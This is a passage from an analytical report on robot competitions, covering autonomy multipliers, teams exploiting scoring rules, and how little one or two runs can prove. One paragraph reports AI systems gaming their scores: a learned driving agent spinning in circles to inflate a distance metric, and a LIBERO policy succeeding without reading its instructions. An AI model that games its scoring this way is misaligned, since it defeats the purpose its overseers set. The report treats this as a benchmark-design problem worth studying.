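Two runs are too few to measure the difference. If the comparison had used the third-placed autonomous Honor robot, the multiplier would have been about 1.10. But the method would still be wrong with more runs, because it measures only how much time a robot loses by navigating for itself. If engineers eliminated that loss, the calculated multiplier would fall to 1, and a robot that needed a driver would rank level with an equally fast robot that didn't. Organisers who want to reward autonomy would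 have to add a bonus for it, and they can't work out the size of that bonus from race times.

The multiplier for remote control depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose a security company pays 10 yuan an hour to run a patrol robot and 30 yuan an hour for an operator. An hour of remote-controlled patrol costs four times as much as an hour of autonomous patrol, so the company might reasonably use a multiplier of 4. A manufacturer that wants to know whether its motors overheat would use 1. Both numbers are defensible, and the security company's also depends on wages.

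Liang Liang, a deputy director of the development zone that hosts the half marathon, called autonomy "the core goal of the competition" in Yang (2025), *Stricter race rules planned for second robot half-marathon*. After the race, Liang told Xinhua that the multiplier was meant to encourage research on autonomous navigation. The multiplier is therefore best understood as an incentive, so the organisers did not need to show that autonomy was worth exactly 20 per cent.

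The incentive's effect is uncertain. Yang and Li (2026) report in *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon* that the year before, engineers carrying computers had run after their robots. The rise to about 40 per cent autonomous teams is impressive, but the technology improved greatly in the same year, so the new rule can't explain all of it. Most teams chose remote control despite the multiplier, probably because they expected their robots to lose more than 20 per cent by navigating alone, or feared that the robots would not finish at all.

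Ranking the two groups together also makes a placing harder to interpret. Under the 1.2 rule, a remote-controlled robot that takes 50 minutes ties with an autonomous one that takes an hour. Their shared position doesn't show that the remote-controlled robot ran faster or that the other steered itself.

### One ranking or two

Ranking remote-controlled and autonomous robots separately would remove the need for a multiplier. The leading times would have been 48:19 under remote control and 50:26 for autonomous robots, and anyone could have seen which ability each time reflected.

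The main argument for a joint ranking is that if remote-controlled robots had their own title, a team could win it every year and have little reason to develop navigation. Another is that the field is small. In 2025 only six of about 20 teams finished, so two rankings would have left very few robots in each.

Separate rankings would still require someone to define autonomy. The 2025 rules let robots run autonomously, "follow along" or take commands from an engineer, according to the Beijing government's *Insider Details of Humanoid Robot Marathon Regulations Unveiled* (2025). A robot that follows a person needs no joystick, but the person still chooses its path. In 2026 the organisers offered every team help with mapping the course. In Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, said that running a known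 route without a pilot counted as autonomy for that task, but he called it "specialized autonomy". Neither a multiplier nor a separate ranking would distinguish such a robot from one that could find its way through a new city.

Ranking autonomous and remote-controlled robots separately is better for judging what they can do. Organisers can still award the prize on a joint ranking if they publish the unadjusted results and each robot's control method. The half marathon's leading results included both, so readers can calculate the break-even multiplier. A Games score published alone would be harder to interpret, because 50 points out of 100 could mean that a robot did half the work autonomously or all of it by remote control.

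### Comparing the 2025 and 2026 winners

The 2026 champion ran about 3.2 times as fast as the 2025 champion, finishing in 50:26 rather than 2:40:42, but the two robots were probably controlled differently. iRunFar (2026) describes the 2025 winner, Tiangong Ultra, as remote-controlled, and photographs in Xinhua's *Beijing E-Town Half-Marathon and Humanoid Robots Half-Marathon* (2025) show engineers running beside it. The photographs don't show whether the engineers were steering the robot, guiding it along the course or waiting to catch it.

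If Tiangong Ultra was remote-controlled, it is more directly comparable with the 48:19 robot, which was 3.3 times as fast. The 2026 rule would then have raised Tiangong Ultra's time to 3:12:50, making the autonomous champion's result look 3.8 times as good. All three figures indicate great progress, but the 3.8 figure partly reflects the organisers' preference for autonomy and shouldn't be cited as an increase in running speed.

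### Batteries, spare robots and a fall near the finish

As with steering, organisers have to decide which kinds of physical help to allow and how much to penalise each. In 2025 teams could change batteries and replace the robot during the race. They received a time penalty for replacing the robot or for changing batteries away from a supply station, according to CGTN's *New rules defined for world's 1st humanoid robot half-marathon* (2025). The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH-backed robot triumphs in historic half-marathon* (2025) reports that some trainers physically supported their robots.

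The team from Noetix Robotics came second in 3:27:50 after changing its robot once, according to China Daily's *World's first humanoid robot half-marathon held in Beijing*. The result is evidence that the team could keep a robot moving along the course for that long. Neither machine ran the full 21 kilometres, so no penalty for the change, however large, could make the result evidence that either was able to.

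For 2026 the organisers announced heavier penalties for replacing robots and for changing batteries on the track. They also told remote-control operators to stay in their vehicles unless they had to get out. *从能跑能跳到能干活,2026机器人半马释放产业升级信号* (李, 2026) reports that autonomous teams could still receive human help in four situations. Xinhua photographed engineers changing the batteries of two robots in the autonomous category. In this race, an "autonomous" robot was therefore one that nobody steered, though people could still help it in other ways.

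The help that mattered most may have come just before the finish. *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon* (Yang, 2026) reports that the winner hit a barricade, fell, and finished after "adjustments by staff". *Honor robot takes top honours in Beijing half marathon* (RTHK, 2026), which carries a Reuters report, also says that people had to help the winner up metres from the line.

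Accounts differ on which robot fell. Most, including Scientific American's, say it was the winner, but they may not all be independent. The website BroBible (2026) says it was the remote-controlled robot that finished in 48:19. Yang adds that the robot that fell had led from the beginning, which fits the remote-controlled robot better because it started first. The two robots shared a name and a maker, so reporters could easily have confused them.

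If the robot that received help was the winner, the result depended on the penalty for that help as well as on the 1.2 multiplier. A one-minute penalty would probably have made the runner-up champion, since it finished only about half a minute behind. A penalty of more than 7 minutes and 33 seconds would have put the winner behind the remote-controlled robot. The DRC's ten-minute penalty for a reset would have done so, giving the winner a time of 1:00:26, behind all three of the other Honor robots.

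It is unclear whether the judges imposed a penalty. Yang calls 50:26 a net time, which in the announced formula means the time before penalties. If the robot that fell was the winner, the help evidently did not disqualify it. Under a rule that ended the run at the first human touch, the same performance would have counted as a failure to finish. In its desert tests, Stanford measured the distance covered before a person had to take over. By that measure the run would have been almost perfect, because a robot that first needed help 20 metres from the line would have covered 99.9 per cent of the course alone.

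These results differ so much because each rule measures something different. A company that can station staff along a route may care mostly about the total time, including the delay after a fall. For a user whose robot has to work where nobody can reach it, a single fall it can't recover from ends the job. The organisers already had a judge in a golf cart follow each robot and record violations, battery changes and penalties. If they published those records beside the unadjusted times, both users could work out the result that matters to them.

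## How teams exploit the rules

Every scoring rule, such as a multiplier for remote control, changes which points are easiest to earn. Teams read the rules closely, and some find a way to score without the ability the organisers meant to test. This is rule exploitation, which is easy to confuse with clever engineering, special-purpose design or cheating.

One way to tell whether a team is exploiting the rules is to restate the task as someone who wanted the job done would describe it, and ask whether the team would still have an advantage. In the restaurant contest at the 2026 Games, robots put a snack in a microwave and turned the dial to five minutes. A customer would say "heat this for five minutes". If the judges gave points for turning the dial whether or not there was food inside, a team could score with an empty microwave, but it would lose that advantage if the task were judged by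 the customer's description.

| Kind of move | Invented example | Does the advantage survive the new wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Clever engineering | Soft fingertips that can turn almost any dial | Yes |
| Special-purpose design | A finger moulded to fit this dial | Yes, but only with this microwave |
| Rule exploitation | The robot leaves the snack on the counter and turns the dial | No |
| Cheating | A team member secretly sets the dial by hand | No, and it breaks the rules |

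To detect special-purpose design, organisers have to bring a different microwave. Restating the task does not expose it, because a robot with a finger moulded for the original microwave still heats the snack. Organisers also need the rule book to tell an exploit from cheating.

Whether a team has exploited the rules can depend on who restates the task. According to Correll and colleagues, Amazon's 2015 contest was meant to give researchers a problem that combined vision, movement and grasp planning (working out how to take hold of an object), and in the long term to help automate warehouses. Eight of the 13 teams that scored used some form of suction, which needs only one flat patch on the object and makes most grasp planning unnecessary. Only two of the 25 products, a wire-mesh pencil cup and a set of foam balls, were hard to pick up this way.

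Suction was good engineering if the task was to get products off a shelf, but it avoided the problem if the task was to show progress in grasping. *Robots Assembling Machines* takes the second view and criticises the contest for turning out to be mostly about recognising objects. Both views are fair, so whether a move counts as an exploit depends on what the contest was for, and anyone who calls it one has to state that purpose.

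### Dribbling bars, chip-kickers and own goals

In RoboCup's small-size league, wheeled robots up to 18 centimetres across play with a golf ball. Cameras above the field track the robots and ball, and each team's computer steers its robots by radio without human help. Weitzenfeld, Biswas and colleagues (2015), in *RoboCup Small-Size League*, recall that the robots of 1997 could move the ball only by bumping into it. Later robots had an electromagnetic kicker that could shoot at up to 15 metres per second, although the rules capped shots at a lower speed. Most teams added a chip-kicker, which lobs the ball over opponents, and a dribbling bar, a spinning roller that keeps the ball against the robot by giving it backspin.

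Anderson and colleagues compare dribbling with this bar to picking the ball up and turning round with it. They argue that teams came to depend on such devices because the devices are easier to develop than good artificial intelligence. A robot with a roller does not have to control the ball through careful movement, and one that can lob the ball over a defender has less need to find a way past. The matches therefore provide little evidence of either ability.

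The rules permit rollers that hold the ball, and these would still help if the task were only to outscore the other team. But RoboCup's stated aim is to beat human footballers by 2050, and the criticism is sound by that standard because human football has nothing like these rollers.

The argument is less convincing as a claim about the whole league. Once every serious team has a roller and two kickers, this equipment no longer separates the best teams from the rest, and they have to compete on something else. Weitzenfeld and colleagues describe research on planned passes, on learning an opponent's tactics, and on a 2013 program that lured defenders out of position. Anderson's group helps run a rival competition and Weitzenfeld's group belongs to the league, so both have a stake in the argument.

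In the RoboCup Small Size League, a robot with a chip-kicker could lob the ball over the other robots from its own half and score directly, without passing or positioning. Weitzenfeld and colleagues, who were part of the league, called this "unintelligent" play and wanted a rule against it. According to its *Rules*, the league stopped allowing chip-kicked goals in 2018.

Own goals were a purer exploit, since nobody who wants a team to win by as much as possible would want it to score against itself. A match in the RoboCup Small Size League used to end as soon as one team led by ten goals, but in the group stage an 11–1 win was worth more than a 10–0 win. A team leading 9–0 therefore had reason to put the ball in its own net and then score twice more. The league acknowledged that own goals had become "a valid strategy", and from 2019 it ended matches once either team had scored ten.

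### One victim, several sensors

In RoboCup Rescue, robots search a mock disaster site for simulated victims. In 2005 a team could multiply its score for a victim by detecting it with several kinds of sensor. Anderson and colleagues explain that an operator could exploit this by finding a victim through the robot's camera, then using the heat, motion and carbon dioxide sensors to report the same victim again.

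The rule had some basis, since a rescuer might well want a second sensor to check that a victim is alive. But the robot didn't have to find anything to earn the extra points, because the operator already knew where to point it, so a high score partly reflected that the team had bought more sensors. If the task had been to find as many victims as possible, the extra sensors would have earned points only if they led to more victims.

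A scoring formula can also allow unforeseen exploits. *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (2019) describes a contest at a machine-learning conference in which a measure called "Traveled Distance" at first counted only speed, not progress along the lane, so a vehicle could score highly by spinning in circles as fast as possible. The organisers note that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most points, is well known for finding such loopholes. The policy that did well on LIBERO without reading its instructions had likewise learned only what the score required.

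### Foam cubes and a ramp

The first grasping contest at IROS, a large robotics conference, was held in 2016 to test how well robots grasp and use objects of different shapes. *Robots Assembling Machines* reports that the winners stuck foam cubes to all the objects. Their robot, a two-armed Baxter, was not precise enough to do the tasks otherwise, but it could hold the cubes, which gave every object the same easy handle.

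The cubes seem to help a robot stir a drink with a spoon, but only if somebody has prepared the spoon first. A person who wants a robot to use ordinary cutlery would not accept that condition. Atkeson and colleagues report a similar change in the DRC, where IHMC and MIT each added a handle to the car for the robot to hold while driving. This change is milder because a rescue service could fit a handle to its own vehicle once, whereas a household robot would need a cube on every new object.

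Pouring water was another task in the IROS series that robots could complete without the intended ability. It was supposed to be hard because the water level in a transparent cup is difficult to detect with a camera. Sun and colleagues, who organised the contests, say that every team completed the task with a fixed pouring motion, and doubt that any robot could detect the water level. The robots would presumably have poured just as much into a cup that was already half full.

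Amazon's 2016 contest gave points for items in a plastic box called the tote and deducted points for dropped ones. According to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016*, all the best robots except Delft's had the tote below the shelf and began by moving a board into place as a ramp. If a robot lost its grip, the item slid into the tote and the team still earned the points. The score therefore did not measure how securely these robots held items.

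Delft had also considered a ramp. It rejected the idea because the rail under its robot left no room for a sturdy one, not because it thought the trick unfair. Delft still narrowly won the picking task. It and a team called PFN both scored 105 points, and the results list Delft first, with a first pick after 30 seconds compared with 67 for PFN. A correct pick was worth at least ten points, so a single item sliding down the ramp could have given PFN the points it needed to tie. The equal scores are therefore no evidence that the two robots were equally good at holding on to products.

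Whether the ramp was an exploit again depends on the purpose. It would satisfy someone who wants the products in the box undamaged, but finding out how often a robot drops things would require watching the video.

### Choosing debris over rough terrain

The DRC's organisers openly offered a choice between debris and cinder blocks, so it was hardly a loophole, even though it let wheeled robots avoid uneven ground. CHIMP, which moved on tracks, ploughed through the debris.

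Atkeson and colleagues were surprised that tracked and four-legged robots avoided the blocks, because engineers had originally recommended them over two-legged ones for rough terrain. NimbRo, Aero and RoboSimian avoided both the blocks and the stairs. Teams with two-legged robots also chose what suited their machines. WPI-CMU had found that its robot's feet jammed when it shuffled through the debris and that clearing the pieces by hand took too long.

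Wheeled and legged robots both succeeded if the task is to get past the rubble by any available route. The wheeled robots are best seen as a special-purpose design that would lose its advantage if the only route led over the blocks. The task score is a poor basis for comparing wheels with legs, because each kind of robot faced a different obstacle.

Teams don't take every advantage a course offers. Larger feet make a walking robot more stable, and Atkeson and colleagues note that on the DRC course a foot could usefully have been as big as a cinder block. No team built feet that big. Rebuilding a robot for one task is expensive, and such large feet might have been a nuisance in the car.

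### Why exploits persist

Complaints about loopholes are almost as old as the contests. According to a history cited by Anderson and colleagues, entrants in the American competitions that began in 1991 had to explain that they had done well through good science and not loopholes or last-minute hacks.

They argue that exploits last mainly because teams help to write the rules. A team that has spent years on a specialised device wants to keep using it. In RoboCup Rescue, most teams relied at least partly on remote control, so rules that favoured autonomy would have put them at a disadvantage, and such rules were rare. In the RoboCup Small Size League, the teams' influence is formal, because the leaders of the teams from the previous competition elect all the members of the technical committee that maintains the rules.

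The other explanation is money, since robot competitions are expensive and a fast, exciting match draws the public. Anderson and colleagues thought dribbling bars and chip-kickers would probably never disappear, partly because teams had invested in them and partly because the devices make the game look good. They also mention AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which stayed in RoboCup long after Sony stopped making it, in part because it looked cute.

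As predicted, dribbling bars are still legal. In 2015 the league doubled the distance a robot may dribble, from half a metre to a metre, although it also introduced a larger field that year. But a committee elected by the teams has restricted what the devices can do. It cut the maximum ball speed from 10 metres per second to 8 in 2012 and 6.5 in 2018. It also banned chip-kicked goals. Teams with an interest in a device can evidently agree to limit it, at least when the limit affects them all equally.

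Hauser and colleagues view outside influence on the rules more favourably, and consider the use of feedback from many stakeholders a mark of successful competitions. Teams know better than anyone which rules are unclear, and they may leave if organisers ignore them. *RoboCup@Home* (Matamoros, Seib and colleagues, 2019), an account of a league for household robots, reports that teams often "panic and complain" about the next year's changes and lose interest when the difficulty rises too quickly. The danger Anderson and colleagues describe is greatest when competing teams are the only stakeholders with a vote, because customers or researchers without a robot in the contest would have less reason to protect an old device.

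### How each remedy invites the next exploit

Organisers can patch the rules every year, but a new contest may leave the same loophole open. At the first IROS contest, teams could decide where the objects stood, so a robot could repeat movements with little need to look. From 2017, organisers placed the objects at random within agreed areas. That year they also introduced an assembly contest, in which teams could still choose the position of the board. Most teams in that contest used lead-through programming, in which a person moves the robot's arm by hand and the robot then replays the movement.

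The organisers responded in 2019 by placing the board and parts at random and offering teams the design drawings, so a robot that located the board could calculate where each hole was. Many more teams then used cameras or force sensors. But newer robots had made lead-through programming much faster, and teams that used it still scored well by programming the tasks worth the most points first. Sun and colleagues now suggest prescribing the order of assembly, which would stop teams from choosing the most valuable tasks, and changing the parts without notice, which would make recorded movements less useful.

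Organisers can also ban equipment. In RoboCup@Home, the household league, the noise at the venue can reach 85 decibels, so teams gave the person speaking to the robot a wireless or headset microphone. The league banned these to make conversation more natural, and teams turned to directional microphones. Matamoros and colleagues recount what happened next:

1. By 2014 many robots understood so little that the league tested speech recognition separately and let teams give commands in other ways.
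2. In 2015 the league required printed QR codes as the alternative, but this did not solve the problem.
3. The league decided that the robots' real difficulty was working out what a command meant. In 2016 it gave teams a program that generated the official commands.

Teams could now prepare for the kinds of sentences this program produced, and the people talking to the robots were nearly always team members. Matamoros and colleagues conclude that the league had still not properly tested natural conversation. The ban removed one aid, but the league had to introduce others for the robots to do anything at all.

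Changes to partial credit had a similar effect. *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home* (2019) explains that the league once gave points only for a completed task, which revealed almost nothing about individual abilities. It then divided tasks into steps that a robot had to complete in order, so a robot that failed to notice an open door could go no further, even if it was excellent at handling objects. The league therefore let robots skip some steps or get help with them. This is fairer, but teams that can choose which points to pursue tend to choose the easy ones. In a table-setting test in 2017, according to Matamoros and colleagues, every team went for objects that were easy to grasp and none tried to place cutlery or pour a drink. The best score was 5.1 per cent of the maximum.

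A third approach is to remove aids from the surroundings. RoboCup football leagues removed the walls that kept robots on the field and the coloured markers that robots used to work out where they were. The four-legged league cut its marker posts from four to two in 2007, according to Bowdoin RoboCup's *2007 Rules* (2007). Without these aids, robots had to rely more on the remaining regularities, such as the white lines. At the 1999 tournament, one of Anderson's colleagues had to repaint the centre lines at two in the morning because a team had shown that they were 2 millimetres too wide and said its vision system could not cope. Similarly, when RoboCup Rescue replaced the flat floor in its easiest area with sloping panels, teams had reason to build for those particular slopes instead of for rough ground in general.

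HuroCup, the humanoid competition that Anderson's group helps to run, dealt with one exploit more gradually. In 2004 about half the teams in its obstacle race used infrared distance sensors, which the organisers regarded as specialised hardware. The organisers responded by adding holes and gates, which these sensors can't easily detect. Fewer teams then used the sensors, and few complained when the organisers banned them for 2009. HuroCup also leaves colours and measurements deliberately loose, so a team can't object to a 2-millimetre discrepancy, and it adds up scores from several events, so hardware built for one event is a burden in the others. The organisers' own account is the only evidence for how well this worked, but the method has a clear advantage over an immediate ban, because teams lose the benefit of a device before they have to give it up.

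Sometimes the best response to an exploit is to allow it. To prevent curved shots, the small-size league had banned dribbling bars that spin the ball sideways, but teams found that they could curve the ball with legal bars too. After two tournaments the league decided that these shots were not unfairly strong and were worth exploring, and it lifted the ban in 2019.

Patching the rules makes results harder to compare. Matamoros and colleagues say that RoboCup@Home's scores can't measure progress over the years because the rules, points and difficulty change every time. The league has since considered raising the difficulty only every third year, with small adjustments in between, according to *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home*. This plan would make scores comparable for a few years, but it would also give teams longer to find and refine their exploits.

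### When a customer would prefer the exploit

Engineers often reply that a trick that works is a good solution. A warehouse owner, for example, has no reason to pay for robotic fingers if a suction cup works. Correll and colleagues suggest that simple methods may be more promising for important applications, although they also value general-purpose robots. In their survey after the 2015 contest, 15 of 25 teams agreed that robots could become widely used without capable, human-like hands.

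A trick is defensible when the customer could also use it at a reasonable cost. A warehouse could fit one ramp beneath each shelf where a robot works and use it for years, but it could not stick a foam cube to every product it sells. Extra sensors that report the same victim again don't help a rescue service find more people, and a car that drives in circles isn't useful to a customer.

A contest's scoring may also leave out something a customer needs. Most teams in the 2015 contest programmed their robots to choose items by expected points. This makes sense in a contest, where a robot can skip an awkward product and still win, but Correll and colleagues point out that a warehouse has to pick every item in the order.

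Even when a shortcut is a reasonable way for a robot to do the task, it can make the benchmark misleading. Suppose two robots each deliver nine items, but one places all nine and the other drops three of them onto a ramp. A customer with a ramp can treat the robots as equals. But a researcher would be wrong to read their scores as a measure of grasping, and so would a customer who wants to use the robots somewhere without a ramp. Judges could have prevented both mistakes by recording which items each robot placed and which slid down the ramp.

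Suction raises the same problem less obviously. The bins in 2015 held only a few products side by side, while a bin in a working warehouse may hold dozens pressed together. A suction cup must attach to a clear surface, and a tightly packed book may show only its spine. The contest was good evidence that suction works on loosely filled shelves, but a company with crowded shelves would have to test it on those.

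## How much a few runs can prove

Even when a team uses no loophole, its score may depend a lot on luck, because most contests count only one or two runs. In SubT the prize depended on a single one-hour run. The DRC and the Avatar XPRIZE gave the leading teams two runs and counted each team's better run.

The number of runs was limited for practical reasons. The Avatar final had only one course, and a run could last 25 minutes. Twenty runs for each of the 17 finalists would have taken up to 142 hours, not counting robot setup and judge training, and few judges or robots would last that long.

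### What two successes can show

A robot that completes a course in both of its runs has an observed success rate of 100 per cent. A buyer would want to know its true rate, meaning the share of runs it would complete if it repeated the course indefinitely under the same conditions. Two runs leave the true rate very uncertain. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

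One common version is the 95 per cent Wilson interval. If a robot with a true success rate of *p* makes *n* runs, its observed rate will usually be within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, where the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The interval contains every *p* that is within this distance of the rate actually observed. If all *n* runs succeed, the lowest such *p* is *n*/(*n* + 3.84), where 3.84 is the square of 1.96. For two runs, that is 2/5.84, or about 34 per cent.

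Two successes in two runs are therefore compatible with a robot that fails about two times in three. Such a robot would succeed twice in a row about 12 per cent of the time, too often to rule it out. The exact interval, a more cautious method, puts the lower limit of the robot's success rate at 16 per cent.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0% | 0–66% |
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 9–91% |
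| 2 of 2 | 100% | 34–100% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72–100% |
| 35 of 35 | 100% | 90–100% |

After two runs each, even a team with no successes and a team with two have overlapping ranges of plausible success rates. If two equally good teams make two runs each and complete the course twice in total, there is a one-in-three chance that the same team had both successes.

The interval accounts only for luck on one course under unchanged conditions. It doesn't show how a robot would do on other courses, and conditions change during a contest because teams repair and adjust their robots overnight.

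### The Avatar final's 28 runs

Sixteen teams ran on the first day of the Avatar final and the best 12 ran again on the second, making 28 runs. Hauser and colleagues report that four teams completed all ten tasks, in a total of six runs. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* lists each team's time for each task, so readers can count the tasks each team completed on each day.

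| Team, in final order | Tasks, day 1 | Tasks, day 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NimbRo | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Pollen Robotics | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Team Northeastern | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| AVATRINA | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| i-Botics | 9 | 4 | −5 |
| Team UNIST | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Inbiodroid | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Team SNU | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| AlterEgo | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Dragon Tree Labs | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| Avatar-Hubo | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Last Mile | 5 | 5 | 0 |

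Hauser and colleagues attribute most of the two-point gains to better operator training, hardware changes or software tweaks, so the changes in score reflect the operator as well as the robot. The five-point loss followed an unexpected software or network failure early in the run. Each team also had a different judge on the second day.

Counting only each team's better run raised the 12 teams' average from 7.75 tasks, across all 24 runs, to 8.3. If the organisers had averaged each team's two runs, i-Botics would have dropped from fifth to ninth on tasks. Counting the better run is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a robot can do when everything works, but someone who had to rely on the robot every day would learn more from the average.

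Four teams completed the course, but with slightly worse luck only two would have. AVATRINA finished with 13 seconds left, after a software restart that took 2 minutes and 10 seconds. Team Northeastern lost its first drill and needed the organisers' spare. Without it, the team would have completed only eight tasks, as it had the day before.

The evidence that NimbRo had the best system is much stronger. Both of its runs were faster than any other team's completed run, and it had also won the semifinal. A few runs can identify a clear winner even when they can't reliably rank the teams in the middle.

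After the contest, NimbRo's team tested its robot with 35 operators, 32 of whom had never used it. All 35 completed three tasks similar to those in the final, which gives a lower limit of 90 per cent on the success rate. However, the test took place in the team's own building, and in nine of the newcomers' runs staff put back bottles that had fallen out of reach. The test therefore gives a more precise estimate than the contest, but for an easier task.

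### Steadier scores from the judges

Judges could award up to five more points for how present they felt and how well they could see, hear and use the system. These scores changed much less between runs than the task scores did, mostly by half a point or less.

This makes the judges' scores look more reliable, but they had less room to change. Their scale was half as long, and nine of the 12 teams had 4.5 or 5 points in the final table. A score that is nearly the same for every team will be steady from day to day, but it won't help much to tell them apart.

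The judges disagreed more in the detailed survey they filled in after each run. On 21 of the 23 questions, two ratings of the same system typically differed by 0.9 to 1.6 points on a five-point scale. Two ratings picked at random from the whole field would typically have differed by about 1.4 to 2.3 points. So the judges agreed about a system more than chance would predict, but far from completely. They agreed more closely about the top four teams, perhaps because those systems were easier to understand or because judges differed in how harshly they marked weak ones.

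### When the first failure ends the run

The organisers ended an Avatar run as soon as the robot failed a task, which made the scores much more sensitive to luck. Suppose a robot has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of ten tasks. If it can attempt all of them, it will complete nine on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. If the first failure ends the run, the average falls to 5.9 and the standard deviation rises to 3.8. The robot is equally capable in both cases, but under the second rule one mistake can lose it from one to ten points.

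The actual tasks varied in difficulty, and no team failed the first three, but this did happen to i-Botics. On the first day its robot chose the right canister, put it in its slot, drove through a narrow passage and used the drill. On the second day it failed during the long drive before these tasks, so it had no chance to do any of them. Its score of four therefore doesn't mean that it could do only four of the tasks.

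A team called Tangible had even worse luck. While talking to the mission commander, its operator flexed their arms, which unplugged a connector in the robot's arm. The run ended after three tasks. Only the top 12 teams got a second run, so Tangible could not show whether the accident was typical. The rule denied a second run to any team that an accident had pushed out of the top 12, though these teams most needed one to correct a misleading result.

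The rule also affected how teams behaved. Pressing the emergency stop ended the run, and the judges noticed that a few teams hesitated to press it even to protect their robots. Some of these robots broke so badly that they could not make a second attempt.

Hauser and colleagues suggest adding up points across separate tasks in future, as in a decathlon. A robot that dropped a drill would lose the points for the drill but could still try to find the rough stone. This would show more of what each robot can do. But it would be a worse test for jobs in which every step depends on the one before, since a robot that can't open a building's door will never reach the valve inside.

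### How the ranking changed after the semifinal

The semifinal ranking was a poor guide to the final, in which Pollen Robotics rose to second and iCub fell to 14th. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation. For the 15 teams listed under the same name in both rankings, it is about 0.4 (this report's calculation).

The rank correlation is based on the difference between each team's positions, from 1 to 15, in the two rankings. The squares of these differences add up to 334, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 334/(15 × 224), or 0.40. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in seven. The result also depends heavily on one team, iCub, since the correlation for the other 14 teams is 0.61.

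iCub's place in the final came from a single scored run, in which its walking robot completed four tasks, hit a pillar and fell. With a different path past the pillar, it might have finished much higher.

However, the two events tested different things, so the low correlation doesn't measure reliability alone. In the semifinal, judges used the robots to do a jigsaw puzzle with another person, celebrate a business deal and examine a museum piece. Judges' impressions made up about two thirds of the points for these scenarios, compared with a third in the final. The final also required much more driving and handling of objects. A robot that was good for conversation but clumsy with tools could have deserved a high place in the semifinal and a low one in the final.

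The semifinal scores were also so close that small differences in judges' opinions could move a team several places. Only 1.25 points out of 100 separated fourth place from ninth, and even iCub and Pollen Robotics were less than six points apart. One reason for the close scores is that nearly all the robots were good enough for conversation; in 96 per cent of entries, the person beside the robot could understand the operator.

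Network trouble also contributed to iCub's 12-place fall, but its lack of experience with the competition network can't by itself explain the drop. AlterEgo and i-Botics had not used the network at the semifinal either, yet AlterEgo came ninth both times and i-Botics fell only from third to fifth.

### A tie in SubT

CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 tied on 23 points in the SubT final, so the tie-break decided the $2 million first prize. CERBERUS made its last scoring report with more than a minute left, according to Tranzatto and colleagues, while CSIRO Data61 made its last with less than 30 seconds left.

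The tie-break was fair, because it applied to everyone and teams knew that speed mattered. Rouček and colleagues mention that the distance the robots travelled could also separate tied teams. But neither measure is much evidence of which team would find more objects in another hour. A team that finds its 23rd object early and then nothing for the rest of the run isn't clearly better than one that is still scoring at the end.

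CSIRO Data61's later tests give some idea of how much a second run might have differed. Robinson and colleagues had two operators direct the same robots on the same three courses. The operators' scores differed by one object on two courses and were equal on the third. The robots found nearly everything, so the scores had little room to vary, but even a one-object difference would have been enough to change the winner in Louisville.

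CoSTAR's result shows how badly a single run can misrepresent a team. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), the team's own account, reports that a camera failure stopped the team from scoring objects in the first practice run before the final. In a later half-hour run, its robots found 11 objects, or 55 per cent of the total. In the final, faults in the robots' walking or driving systems prevented the team from deploying them normally, and it scored 13 of 40. The 55 per cent is probably a better guide to the team's software, but it also comes from one run, and the team had good reason to emphasise it. The hardware failures would matter as much as the software to a rescue service.

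### Two days at the DRC

At the DRC finals, WPI-CMU's robot performed almost the same on both days, whereas the robot CHIMP had two very different runs and fell, even though it was designed to avoid falls. Atkeson and colleagues say they wrote their paper partly to settle a dispute between the two teams about the reason for this difference. CHIMP's operators were in more of a hurry, which may partly explain it.

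Luck could also explain much of the difference. Suppose each run by either robot had a 25 per cent chance of going badly. About 42 per cent of the time, one robot would have one good run and one bad run while the other had two good runs. Two runs each are too few to show that WPI-CMU's robot was really more consistent.

The timing of the communication failures on the second day was also partly luck. CHIMP lost contact while it was driving, and its car crashed. WPI-CMU's robot was standing still when it had a similar fault, so the team lost only time.

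Counting only each team's better day probably affected the ranking more than either team's consistency did. Atkeson and colleagues believe that, of the teams that attempted every task, only CHIMP and WPI-CMU would have been useful, or perhaps even survived, on both days without people physically rescuing the robot. That excludes KAIST, the winner, and includes Atkeson's own team, so he and his colleagues had an interest in this standard, but the standard is sensible for a disaster site that people can't enter. KAIST's eight points are evidence of what its robot and operators could do on a good day.

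### RoboArena's many small comparisons

A contest can't easily provide dozens of runs per robot, but laboratories that share a type of robot can. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, describe a system in which evaluators at seven universities tested policies on the same kind of robot, a single arm with a two-fingered gripper on a movable table. The paper appeared in June 2025. A comparison worked as follows:

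1. A central server picked two policies at random and did not tell the evaluator which they were.
2. The evaluator chose a scene and wrote an instruction, such as putting a cup in a basket.
3. The robot attempted the task with one policy and then with the other, from nearly the same starting position.
4. The evaluator gave each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, said which policy was better and explained why.

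The evaluators made 612 comparisons among seven policies, or about 29 for each of the 21 possible pairs. Even this many would leave some doubt about a single pair. If one policy won 20 of 29, the Wilson interval for its true win rate would run from 51 to 83 per cent. The ranking is more reliable than the result for a single pair because it combines results from all the pairs, so a policy's wins against a third policy also help to place it.

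The Bradley-Terry model is a standard way to combine pairwise comparisons. It gives each policy an ability score and predicts results from the difference between two scores. Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a one-point lead means about a 73 per cent chance. The model works well if all comparisons are made under the same conditions, but some of the evaluators' tasks were so easy or so hard that both policies performed equally. Atreya and colleagues therefore extended the model to estimate how difficult the tasks were and which policies suited them.

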